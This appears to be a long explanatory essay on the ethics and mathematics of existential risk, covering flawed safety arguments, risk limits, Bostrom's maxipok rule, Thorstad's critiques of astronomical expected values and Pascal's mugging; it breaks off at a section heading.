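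A calculation may report a risk of one in a billion, but that is the risk only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, included the possibility of a mistake:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

*X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound. The report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

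*P*(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times what the report gave. The table uses the same assumptions for other reported risks.

| Risk in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw | How many times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | almost no change |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 100 trillion |

Below a certain point, reporting a smaller probability makes no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Even with a figure that low, the answer on these assumptions would still be one in a million.

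A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one type of lithium.

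The argument that the Brookhaven collider was safe also had a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody could observe a world that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still found an annual risk below one in a trillion, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

The other assumption, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to defend. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe after a flaw is one in a trillion, the total risk from flaws is 10⁻¹⁵, which is about Kent's first limit but still 100,000 times Tonn's. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody really knows what value to use, and argued that anyone who chooses a very low one should justify it.

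Several independent arguments can reduce the problem, since all of them would have to fail. Mangano's analysis gave three reasons why black holes from the collider would not destroy the Earth: they should evaporate; if they didn't evaporate, they could not lose their electric charge; and any that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. On the assumptions in the table, bringing the risk from flaws below 10⁻²⁰ would take six completely independent arguments, and arguments about the same physics are rarely that independent.

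Experience cannot confirm the limit either. Aircraft makers have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion hours of flight, according to *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, but they can test parts separately and learn from millions of flights. In *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?*, a reader who questioned Vasco Grilo's very low estimates noted that only about four billion species have ever existed. If each lasted a million years, their combined experience is 4 × 10¹⁵ years. Even if no species had ever died out from a particular cause, this record could not show that the yearly risk was much below 10⁻¹⁶, which is 10,000 times Tonn's limit.

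### What should a society above the limit do?

All the estimates in the table exceed 10⁻²⁰ by a huge factor. The first is the 2008 poll's median of 19% by 2100, converted into a yearly risk.

| Estimate | Yearly risk of extinction | Multiple of Tonn's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Poll at the 2008 conference | 0.2% | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 10¹⁷ |
| Ng's guess | 0.01% | 10¹⁶ |
| Salotti's estimate for a giant comet | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 million |

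Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, objected that none of the high estimates by researchers and commissions came from a rigorous method. That is a good reason to doubt the first three rows, but those estimates would have to be too high by a factor of at least 10 quadrillion for humanity to be within the limit. Surprisingly, then, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, which extends Tonn's framework to other species, says the standard for human extinction is met "by chance, not by design." If Salotti is right, the risk from a comet alone exceeds a yearly limit of 10⁻²⁰.

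In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) considered what society should do once the risk seems too high. They described the risk over 1,000 years with a lower and an upper probability, which shows how uncertain it is. They matched different patterns of these probabilities with six levels of action, ranging from doing nothing (Level I) to moving to an extreme war footing and organizing the whole economy around preventing extinction (Level VI). The right level also depends on which of three perspectives people adopt: fairness, maintaining options, or "no regrets."

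For example, the comet could give a lower probability of about 2 in 100 billion over 1,000 years, and Stern's assumption an upper one of 63%. If Tonn's limit is yearly, it allows only 10⁻¹⁷ over the same period, and both figures far exceed it. It would still be absurd to respond to them in the same way. A war footing might be reasonable if extinction were more likely than not, but not for a disaster that probably wouldn't happen for trillions of years. The response should therefore depend more on the size of the risk, and how much action would reduce it, than on whether it exceeds the limit.

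A war footing could also lead to the government oppression that Bostrom worried about. Tonn's recent proposals are far milder. Tonn and Tonn suggest that medical schools teach about extinction and that doctors talk to patients about their descendants. They restate the obligation to keep later generations' options open, but give no numerical limit on the risk of extinction.

A limit is most useful for new risks that people can easily avoid, such as a physics experiment that can wait for more safety research. A limit works badly for a project that creates a small risk while reducing a larger one. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids had a one in a trillion chance of accidentally causing extinction, but prevented a one in a billion chance of extinction from an impact. Humanity would be safer with the system, even though it would exceed both Tonn's limit and Kent's.

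## What does the maxipok rule say, and what does it assume?

As Bostrom stated it in 2013, maxipok is the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike a limit such as Tonn's, it has no point at which a risk is low enough for a society to stop reducing it. Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, because people clearly have other moral aims. He wanted it to help altruists set priorities, since he thought altruism was too scarce to waste on projects that feel good but achieve little.

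Bostrom first proposed the rule in 2002, in almost the same words and with the same warning. He described it then as "a kind of satisficing rule," one that aims for a good enough result rather than the best possible. Maxipok divides outcomes into acceptable and catastrophic ones and ignores differences within each group.

Parts of the 2013 paper make a stronger claim. A draft circulating in December 2011 was titled *Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity*. The final title is milder, but Bostrom still wrote in the published version that a moral case can be made that reducing existential risk is "strictly more important than any other global public good." Justifying the word "strictly" requires the full expected-value argument, including its very large numbers, because a rule of thumb with exceptions is not enough.

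### How maxipok differs from maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Maxipok also focuses on disaster, but it depends entirely on probabilities, which maximin ignores.

Bostrom pointed out that nobody can completely rule out extinction. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach the Earth at any moment and destroy it. The worst case is therefore extinction today, whatever anyone does. Maximin ranks actions only by how good they would be in that case, so someone following it would choose a party over an afternoon spent designing an asteroid defence, because the party would be more fun. They would choose the party even if the defence would halve the chance of extinction this century, whereas someone following maxipok would choose the defence.

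### When does the rule give the right answer?

Let *p* be the probability of an OK outcome, *V* the average value of OK outcomes, and *W* the average value of existential catastrophes. Then

*expected value* = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*

If *V* is greater than *W* and nobody can change either of them, the only way to increase the expected value is to increase *p*. Following maxipok then leads to the same choices as maximizing expected value.

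However, actions can change *V*. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok is safe to follow only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. The article tests a stricter rule than Bostrom's. Under this rule, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the article, complained that the post was less clear than the article about this substitution. The difference matters because a few exceptions would refute the strict rule but not a rule of thumb. If the exceptions are common in important decisions, though, the rule of thumb fails too.

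Actions can also change *W*. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, warns that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one more likely, because they may succeed in making the future long but not in making it happy. Maxipok does not count a miserable future as a success, but it treats it as no worse than extinction. Suppose the choice is between two policies:

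| | OK outcome (worth 100) | Extinction (worth 0) | Lasting misery (worth −100) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80 |
| Policy B | 81% | 9% | 10% | 71 |

Maxipok recommends B because B has the higher chance of an OK outcome, although A is clearly better. Bostrom noted that some fates might be much worse than death but chose not to explore them in the paper. Anyone who takes such fates seriously needs a rule that distinguishes between catastrophes by how bad they are.

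The boundary between the two groups is also vague. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable threshold. An event that destroyed 70% would count as an existential catastrophe under the lower threshold but not the higher one. Under the higher threshold, maxipok would require accepting the certain loss of 70% of that value to avoid a 1% chance of extinction.

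### How many lives did Bostrom think were at stake?

The 2013 paper gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold. The first covers only the Earth, and the other two cover every star humanity could ever reach, out to about 15.5 billion light-years. Bostrom's inputs imply about 3 × 10¹⁹ such stars, though he did not give the number.

| | People on Earth | People on other planets | Minds on computers |
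|---|---|---|---|
| How many at a time | 1 billion | 1 billion for every 1,000 stars | 10²⁵ for every star |
| For how long | 1 billion years | 1 billion years | 5 billion years |
| Total life-years | 10¹⁸ | about 10³⁴ | about 10⁵⁴ |
| Total lives of 100 years | 10¹⁶ | about 10³² | about 10⁵² |

The 10²⁵ minds per star come from the figures Bostrom used in 2003. He was much more cautious about biological people, assuming a million around an average star in 2013, down from 10 billion in 2003. The 2013 totals are larger mainly because the 2003 figures were losses per century in a single supercluster, which has about three million times fewer stars than the 2013 estimate covers.

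Bostrom called the two space estimates lower bounds and admitted that several of the inputs were debatable. They are lower bounds on what humanity could achieve if it settled all those stars, not on what it will achieve. To calculate an expected loss, one multiplies each figure by the chance of such a future.

He drew two conclusions about expected value. The first, that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, is correct if the 10¹⁶ lives would otherwise be certain. The second gives the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right, and considers a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The calculation is

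0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

In the published paper, Bostrom instead values this reduction at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives," or 10²⁰ lives. This understates his own case by a factor of 10 billion. He makes a similar mistake when he says that 10⁵⁴ life-years would take 10⁷¹ computer operations, which leaves out the roughly 30 million seconds in a year. The right figure is about 10⁷⁸.

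Neither mistake affects his conclusion, because the argument hardly depends on the exact size of numbers this large. The estimate for minds on computers outweighs the one for the Earth as long as it has more than a 1 in 10³⁶ chance of being right. Whether anyone should act on such small probabilities is a separate problem, and Bostrom acknowledged in a note that it was unresolved.

The estimates also affect how an advocate should judge ordinary charity. Bostrom argued that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than for the lives themselves. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, this is true if saving a billion people changes the risk by more than 1 in 10 million. But nobody knows whether it would raise or lower the risk, so maxipok gives little guidance on most efforts to do good.

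### Failures other than extinction

In 2003, Bostrom's main argument was about the stars that humanity would never use. The 2013 paper pays more attention to the ways in which a surviving humanity could still fail. Bostrom had sorted existential risks into "bangs," "crunches," "shrieks" and "whimpers" in 2002. He now replaced these with four classes based on technological maturity:

| Class | What happens | Example |
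|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | An engineered disease kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilization collapses again and again |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of its potential | Rival groups burn up resources in a race to settle space |
| Subsequent ruination | A good start at maturity later goes permanently wrong | Hostile aliens destroy what humanity has built |

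Bostrom thought people today could do little about the last class except help humanity reach maturity in good condition. He also doubted that endless cycles of collapse were likely, because in each cycle humanity could either break through to maturity or die out. If the combined chance of these outcomes were 10% per cycle, the pattern would have only a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 cycles.

Bostrom considered the other failures comparable in seriousness to extinction, but whether they are depends on which estimate one accepts. Suppose humanity never gets far beyond its present technology, and a billion people at a time live good lives on Earth for a billion years. This future contains the 10¹⁶ lives that, on the cautious estimate, an existential catastrophe would destroy. Yet it counts as an existential catastrophe under the definition, because humanity stagnates. Someone who accepts only the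 cautious estimate therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction but much less reason to fear a comfortable stagnation.

Bostrom also observed that even slight inefficiencies cause very large losses if they last. On the largest estimate, permanently wasting 1% of the future would lose 10⁵⁰ lives. Maxipok does not count this loss because it is not drastic enough to be a catastrophe, so Bostrom's observation is a reason to consider more than the rule.

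### Reasons that do not add up future lives

The 2003 paper was addressed mainly to utilitarians. In 2013, Bostrom argued that many other moral outlooks also support preventing existential catastrophe.

He quoted Robert Adams at greatest length. Adams described a shared human project that includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, science, philosophy, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. He cared about the shape of human history and its continuity with the past, as well as how well people live at each moment. Extinction would end every part of the project, so there is a powerful reason to prevent it. But a policy that makes society more just also advances the project, and Adams gave no rule for weighing that against a small reduction in the risk of extinction. His view supports making survival one of humanity's main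 concerns, but it doesn't support putting survival before everything else.

An existential catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences. If only the preferences of people now alive count, this reason to prevent one is about as strong as the person-affecting case, with some extra weight because they want humanity to continue.

Bostrom suggested that most people would favour reducing existential risk after informed democratic deliberation. Americans ranked extinction risk low in a survey by Coleman and colleagues, but this does not refute his suggestion, because answering a survey is a poor substitute for real deliberation. However, if the public decides how much priority to give existential risk, it might choose only a modest priority.

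Another reason is a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Bostrom wrote that we do not want to be the failing link in the chain. This duty applies even if the future is short, since the next generation must receive its inheritance before it can pass it on. It gives little reason to settle space or reach technological maturity, because a stagnant society could still preserve what it had inherited. He added that religious believers might expect God to be displeased if people destroyed the human species. That is also a reason for care, but it provides no way to weigh that care against other duties.

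Finally, Bostrom argued that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everyone is presumably wrong as well. This supports a near-absolute ban on deliberately destroying humanity, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on deflecting asteroids. He also reasoned that we have more reason to prevent natural disasters that kill more people, and so the most reason to prevent one that kills everyone. If only the victims count, a disaster that kills everyone is barely worse than one that kills 99% of people, so this argument gives preventing extinction only a slightly higher priority.

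### Keeping options open

People disagree about what makes a future good, and the best answer may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom imagined a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but was badly flawed. He concluded that it is better for now to preserve the ability to choose and leave the choice to wiser, better-informed people.

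Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later option value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a long human future would be good, worth 100, and a 50% chance that it would be bad, worth −100. If nobody could ever change course, survival would have an expected value of zero. If later generations would recognize a bad future and end it half of the time, the expected value would be

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25

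Extinction would remove this chance, because nobody would be left to reconsider. Bostrom even thought humanity should ideally gain the means to end its own existence, for use in the unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured doing so.

This argument can persuade someone who doubts that survival is good, but it assumes that later people will both understand what is valuable and act on it. Bostrom made this a condition, saying that their values must not become corrupted in the meantime. The rulers of a permanent dictatorship, for example, might know how to correct a terrible future but not want to.

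Option value is a good reason to treat irreversible losses as worse than reversible ones, even when people lose freedom or knowledge but everyone survives. How much worse depends on the value of what could be lost. In the example, if the future were worth one hundredth as much, the option would be worth 0.25 instead of 25. Without large estimates of the future's value, the argument supports caution about irreversible decisions but not an overriding priority for existential risk.

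To keep its options open, Bostrom argued, humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory, one likely to reach technological maturity safely, rather than a sustainable state. He compared humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for a long time and coast through space for even longer, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Hovering to save fuel would only delay a crash, so the crew should burn it faster to escape the Earth's gravity.

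Faster technological progress is not always safer either. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one. A black ball is a discovery that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction and against which there is no defence. Nuclear weapons could have been like this if they didn't need material that is rare and expensive to make. Humanity may therefore need better judgment and cooperation before it acquires certain technologies. But worldwide surveillance strict enough to stop every misuse could lead to permanent tyranny. Bostrom admitted that minimizing existential risk, unlike the rocket's fuel problem, has no known solution.

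The rocket comparison is more about what to aim for than how much priority to give that aim. It also depends on a long view. People who care only about the next few decades might prefer to slow dangerous technologies indefinitely, just as passengers who cared only about the next few minutes might prefer to hover.

### Why markets and governments do too little

A public good benefits everyone, including those who do not pay, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Markets tend to undersupply such goods because each buyer receives only a small part of the benefit. Bostrom had already applied this reasoning to existential risk in 2002.

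A programme that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, about 340 of them American. At $14.2 million per life, it would be worth $4.8 billion to the United States and $114 billion to the world. Even if every country used that value per life, none would pay $50 billion to fund the programme on its own, because each would count only its own citizens.

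A world government would solve this problem, but it would not solve a second one, which is that almost everyone who benefits has yet to be born. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the programme saves 10 billion lives on average, and people now alive are fewer than one in a million of those who benefit. Bostrom noted that future people would gladly pay enormous sums for a little more safety, but they have no way to pay the people now alive.

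The public-good argument explains why safety is likely to be underfunded, but that does not by itself make safety important. Basic research and clean air are likely to be underfunded for the same reason. If only present people count, the argument supports an agreement among countries to share the cost of every safety measure whose benefits to the world justify its cost. Countries could then spend far more on safety than they do separately, but safety would still compete with other public goods for funding.

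The kind of cooperation needed also varies. Bostrom pointed out that any country with a space industry could build an asteroid defence that protects everyone. Stopping an arms race or a dangerous line of research may require every country to take part, since one that refuses could undo the others' work.

In 2002, Bostrom concluded from this that preemptive force could be justified. He imagined tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, and a few countries that refused to regulate the technology behind them. If persuasion failed, he thought other countries would be justified in using force even before an attack, though no more than necessary. One can accept this without counting future lives, because in his example doing nothing would very probably lead to catastrophe. Counting the large number of future lives would extend the same reasoning to tiny reductions in risk,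 and could then seem to justify a war over almost any suspected danger.

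## Do the enormous expected values hold up?

Bostrom and Matheny each multiply a small reduction in risk by the value of a very large future. If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, that future will probably never arrive, even if humanity survives the next hundred years. Some of their estimates also rely on probabilities so small that multiplying them by the stakes may be a bad way to make decisions.

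### If every century is equally dangerous

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If *r* is 20%, the whole future is worth 4*v*, or four good centuries.

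Now suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk but leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survivors get this century's *v* and then face the same prospects as before, so survival is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which simplifies to *v* ÷ *r*. The project therefore adds

*fr* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *fv*

Removing all of this century's risk adds one century's value, *v*, whether the risk *r* is high or low. When the risk is higher, the project has more risk to remove but less of a future to save. If *r* is 20%, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 5*v*. If *r* is 0.1%, it rises from 999*v* to 1,000*v*. The gain is the same even if the Earth stays habitable forever.

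Thorstad takes this model from Ord. In *High risk, low reward*, he uses it to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In the model, reducing risk cannot have astronomical value if high risk persists, yet these people usually treat the first belief as support for the second.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate values survival at 10 quadrillion lives. With a billion lives per century and a constant existential risk of 20% per century, that value falls to five billion lives. Reducing this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point then saves 50 lives on average instead of 100 million. That is close to the 60 lives it would save if only the six billion people alive in 2003 counted.

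Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one. The table gives Thorstad's results for a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk.

| Value of the *n*th century | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* (no growth) | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| *n* × *v* | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| *n*² × *v* | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| *n*³ × *v* | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | about 75 million *v* |

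The last row roughly represents humanity settling space in every direction at a constant speed. Growth makes safety much more valuable, but mainly when the risk is low. Reducing the risk in every century, not just this one, doesn't add much value either. If the risk starts at 20%, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

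### Thorstad's other charges

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accused advocates of confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over all centuries. Bostrom's figure of 10 quadrillion lives depends on humanity lasting 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). This is about 100,000 times lower than many advocates' estimates for the present century. Thorstad therefore considers Bostrom's reduction in total risk huge, though it seems tiny.

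Ord replied in an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He argued that a project does not have to make later centuries safe if there is some chance that they will become safe anyway. He suggested that even a one in a million chance would be enough, and noted that nautiluses, a family of shelled sea animals, have survived for about 500 million years.

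Ord is right that no single project has to secure humanity's future by itself, but a one in a million chance of reaching that future would still be too low to support Bostrom's figure. It would reduce the expected number of future lives from 10 quadrillion to 10 billion, about as many as are alive now, and his 100 million lives would become 100. Nautiluses are also weak evidence of how long a species will survive if it can build weapons capable of destroying itself.

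Thorstad also objected that analysts who study one danger often ignore the others. Preventing an engineered pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. He recalculated the value of the $250 billion health programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had analysed, assuming it would reduce the risk of extinction from disease by 1% in this century only.

| Estimate of the risk from disease | Original cost per life-year | Cost if total risk is 20% per century | Cost if total risk is 1% per century |
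|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $63,000 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $160,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

The first row starts the survey range at a 0.05% risk, correcting the 0.5% in Thorstad's version. In the last column, it also limits the risk from disease to 1%, because the risk from one danger cannot exceed the total risk. Thorstad compares these costs with the roughly $100 per life-year that the best global health charities need. At a total risk of 20%, the programme costs more than that on every estimate, but it meets the American standard of $100,000 per life-year on the estimates from the survey and from past attacks.

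Finally, he objects that advocates count how many people a planet could support, not how many are likely to live there. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Raising birth rates could then matter more than preventing extinction.

Ord replied that the Earth's capacity is a rough but defensible guide to the long-run population, and probably a better one than extending current trends for millions of years. He has a point, because Geruso and Spears show what happens if people keep having small families for many centuries, and nobody can know whether they will. If there is a 10% chance that the population eventually returns to the Earth's capacity, the expected number of future lives falls only by a factor of about ten.

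### Is this a time of perils?

The most direct answer to the constant-risk model is that the risk will not stay constant. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Sagan's: risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and the risk afterwards is *s* per century. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk then adds

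*fv* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The part after it is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if that risk is 20%. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last follows from the same formula.

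| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10 million | 160,000*v* | 82,000*v* | 27,000*v* | 2,900*v* | 3.7*v* |

A risk of 1 in 10 million per century gives humanity an average future of a billion years, so the last row matches Bostrom's estimate. Making humanity safer now is enormously valuable if the risk soon falls to that level. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

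Sagan and Ord hoped that growing wisdom would lower the risk. Thorstad objects that neither explains how humanity would become wiser or why this would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Uniting the largest countries under one government, for example, would increase the number of people that each decision-maker cares about by a factor of 20 at most. Such a government could still reduce the risk by a larger factor, though, because a single authority could stop an arms race that no country can stop alone.

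Another reason is that richer societies buy more safety, as in Aschenbrenner's model. Thorstad also objects that the model assumes societies divide their resources optimally. Countries underfund safety for the reasons Bostrom gave, so they may stay in danger even if they could afford to escape it.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A disease or a hostile artificial intelligence could travel to Mars with the settlers. Distance would better protect settlements around different stars, because nothing travels faster than light.

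In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked readers of an online forum for the best answer to these objections. Mathers suggested in the discussion that the risk might drop below 1 in 100,000 per century once humanity had about 60 colonies that were still expanding. This is plausible for dangers that strike one planet at a time. But if getting that far takes 5,000 years and the risk until then is 20% per century, humanity has only a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long. At 1% per century, the chance is 60%. Space settlement is therefore a good reason to expect safety only if the coming centuries are not too dangerous.

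Artificial intelligence is the remaining candidate, and Thorstad set it aside as too large a subject for his paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, treats the arrival of superintelligence as a danger humanity faces once, not every century, and suggests that a benign system might remove other dangers. If the whole 20% risk came from this single event, and the later risk were 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of the 20% would be worth 20*v* instead of 0.1*v*. The calculation is sound, but nobody has evidence that such a system would keep people safe for a billion years.

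### How likely does safety have to be?

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argued that the case for preventing extinction does not require confidence that humanity will bring the risk close to zero. If there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever do so, and a 10% chance that, after surviving one danger, it gets there before something else destroys it, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of 100. That reduction hardly matters when the stakes are as large as Bostrom's 10⁵² lives.

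The argument works even without that figure. Dividing the Earth-only estimate of 10 quadrillion lives by 100 leaves 100 trillion. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would then save a trillion lives on average, more than 100 times the number of people now alive. To avoid this conclusion, Thorstad would have to say that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, not just unproven. His objections to the reasons given for expecting it do not show that.

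Bentham's Bulldog also pointed out that a short future could still contain a very large number of good lives. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but after ten centuries humanity learns to support a million times as many good lives. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth about 10,700*v*. The limit of *fv* therefore depends on later centuries being about as valuable as this one, as well as equally dangerous.

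A reader replied that this defence changes the argument, which began with the claim that dangerous technology threatens a vast future. The argument now also requires that people can use some technology to remove nearly all danger and will then create a vast population. Many people who worry about nuclear war or pandemics do not believe this.

The blogger makes a weaker argument from infinity, that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds gives survival infinite expected value. Another reader objected that the same chance remains whatever anyone decides, so every option has infinite expected value. Expected value then gives no reason to prefer safety.

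Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, doubts that preventing extinction makes the best futures more likely at all. Preventing it may only replace the worst futures with slightly better ones. He argues that a pen missing from a desk is probably nearby, not millions of kilometres away, and that a world that narrowly avoids extinction might similarly last only a little longer.

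Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked with Ord and Beckstead in Oxford, replied that preventing a death usually adds a good deal to someone's life expectancy, unless it only delays the death by moments. Whether preventing human extinction only delays it briefly depends on the danger. Deflecting an asteroid leaves the world in the same condition as if the asteroid had never approached, but after a narrowly avoided nuclear war, the weapons and the quarrel may still be there.

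Thorstad could still argue, more generally, that if analysts overlooked three considerations that change their estimates so much, they have probably overlooked others. Mathers has some sympathy with this argument but doesn't think that a very low future risk is an extreme assumption. The argument is a reason to distrust any particular estimate, whether low or high.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad about efforts that would be worthwhile anyway, such as preventing pandemics. He agreed that these can be beneficial, but said this was different from being the best thing to do. He also said he does not believe existential risk is very high. He uses the high estimates in his models to show what follows from them.

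### Pascal's mugging

Expected value can favour prevention even if the chance of achieving lasting safety is far below 1%, because that chance is multiplied by the value of an enormous future. But if the chance can be arbitrarily small, the same reasoning seems to justify absurd decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, posed the problem in *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are shorthand for writing huge numbers. With two arrows, the number is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and with four it is far larger still.

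The threat is almost certainly a lie. But on some formal theories of probability, a claim becomes less likely only as its shortest description gets longer, and adding a few symbols can make the number of victims vastly larger. The expected number of deaths is then enormous, however sceptical the person asked to pay is. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that followed such a theory literally. He said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay.

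Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and the French mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected benefit is

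1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

One way to resist the mugger is to become more sceptical as the promised reward grows. Pascal does this early in the dialogue, when he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less believable than one of 100. If the probability falls faster than the reward rises, the mugger can gain only a limited amount by exaggerating. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we cannot be certain the probability always falls that fast, and that any remaining doubt restores the huge expected value.

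Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response. It resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because of the infinite reward. The objection is that many gods are possible, and some might punish belief. Likewise, some other magician might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. This is a good reply to a stranger whose story has no evidence behind it, but it doesn't apply to asteroids, because we know much more about what an asteroid impact would do than about what magicians want.

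### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

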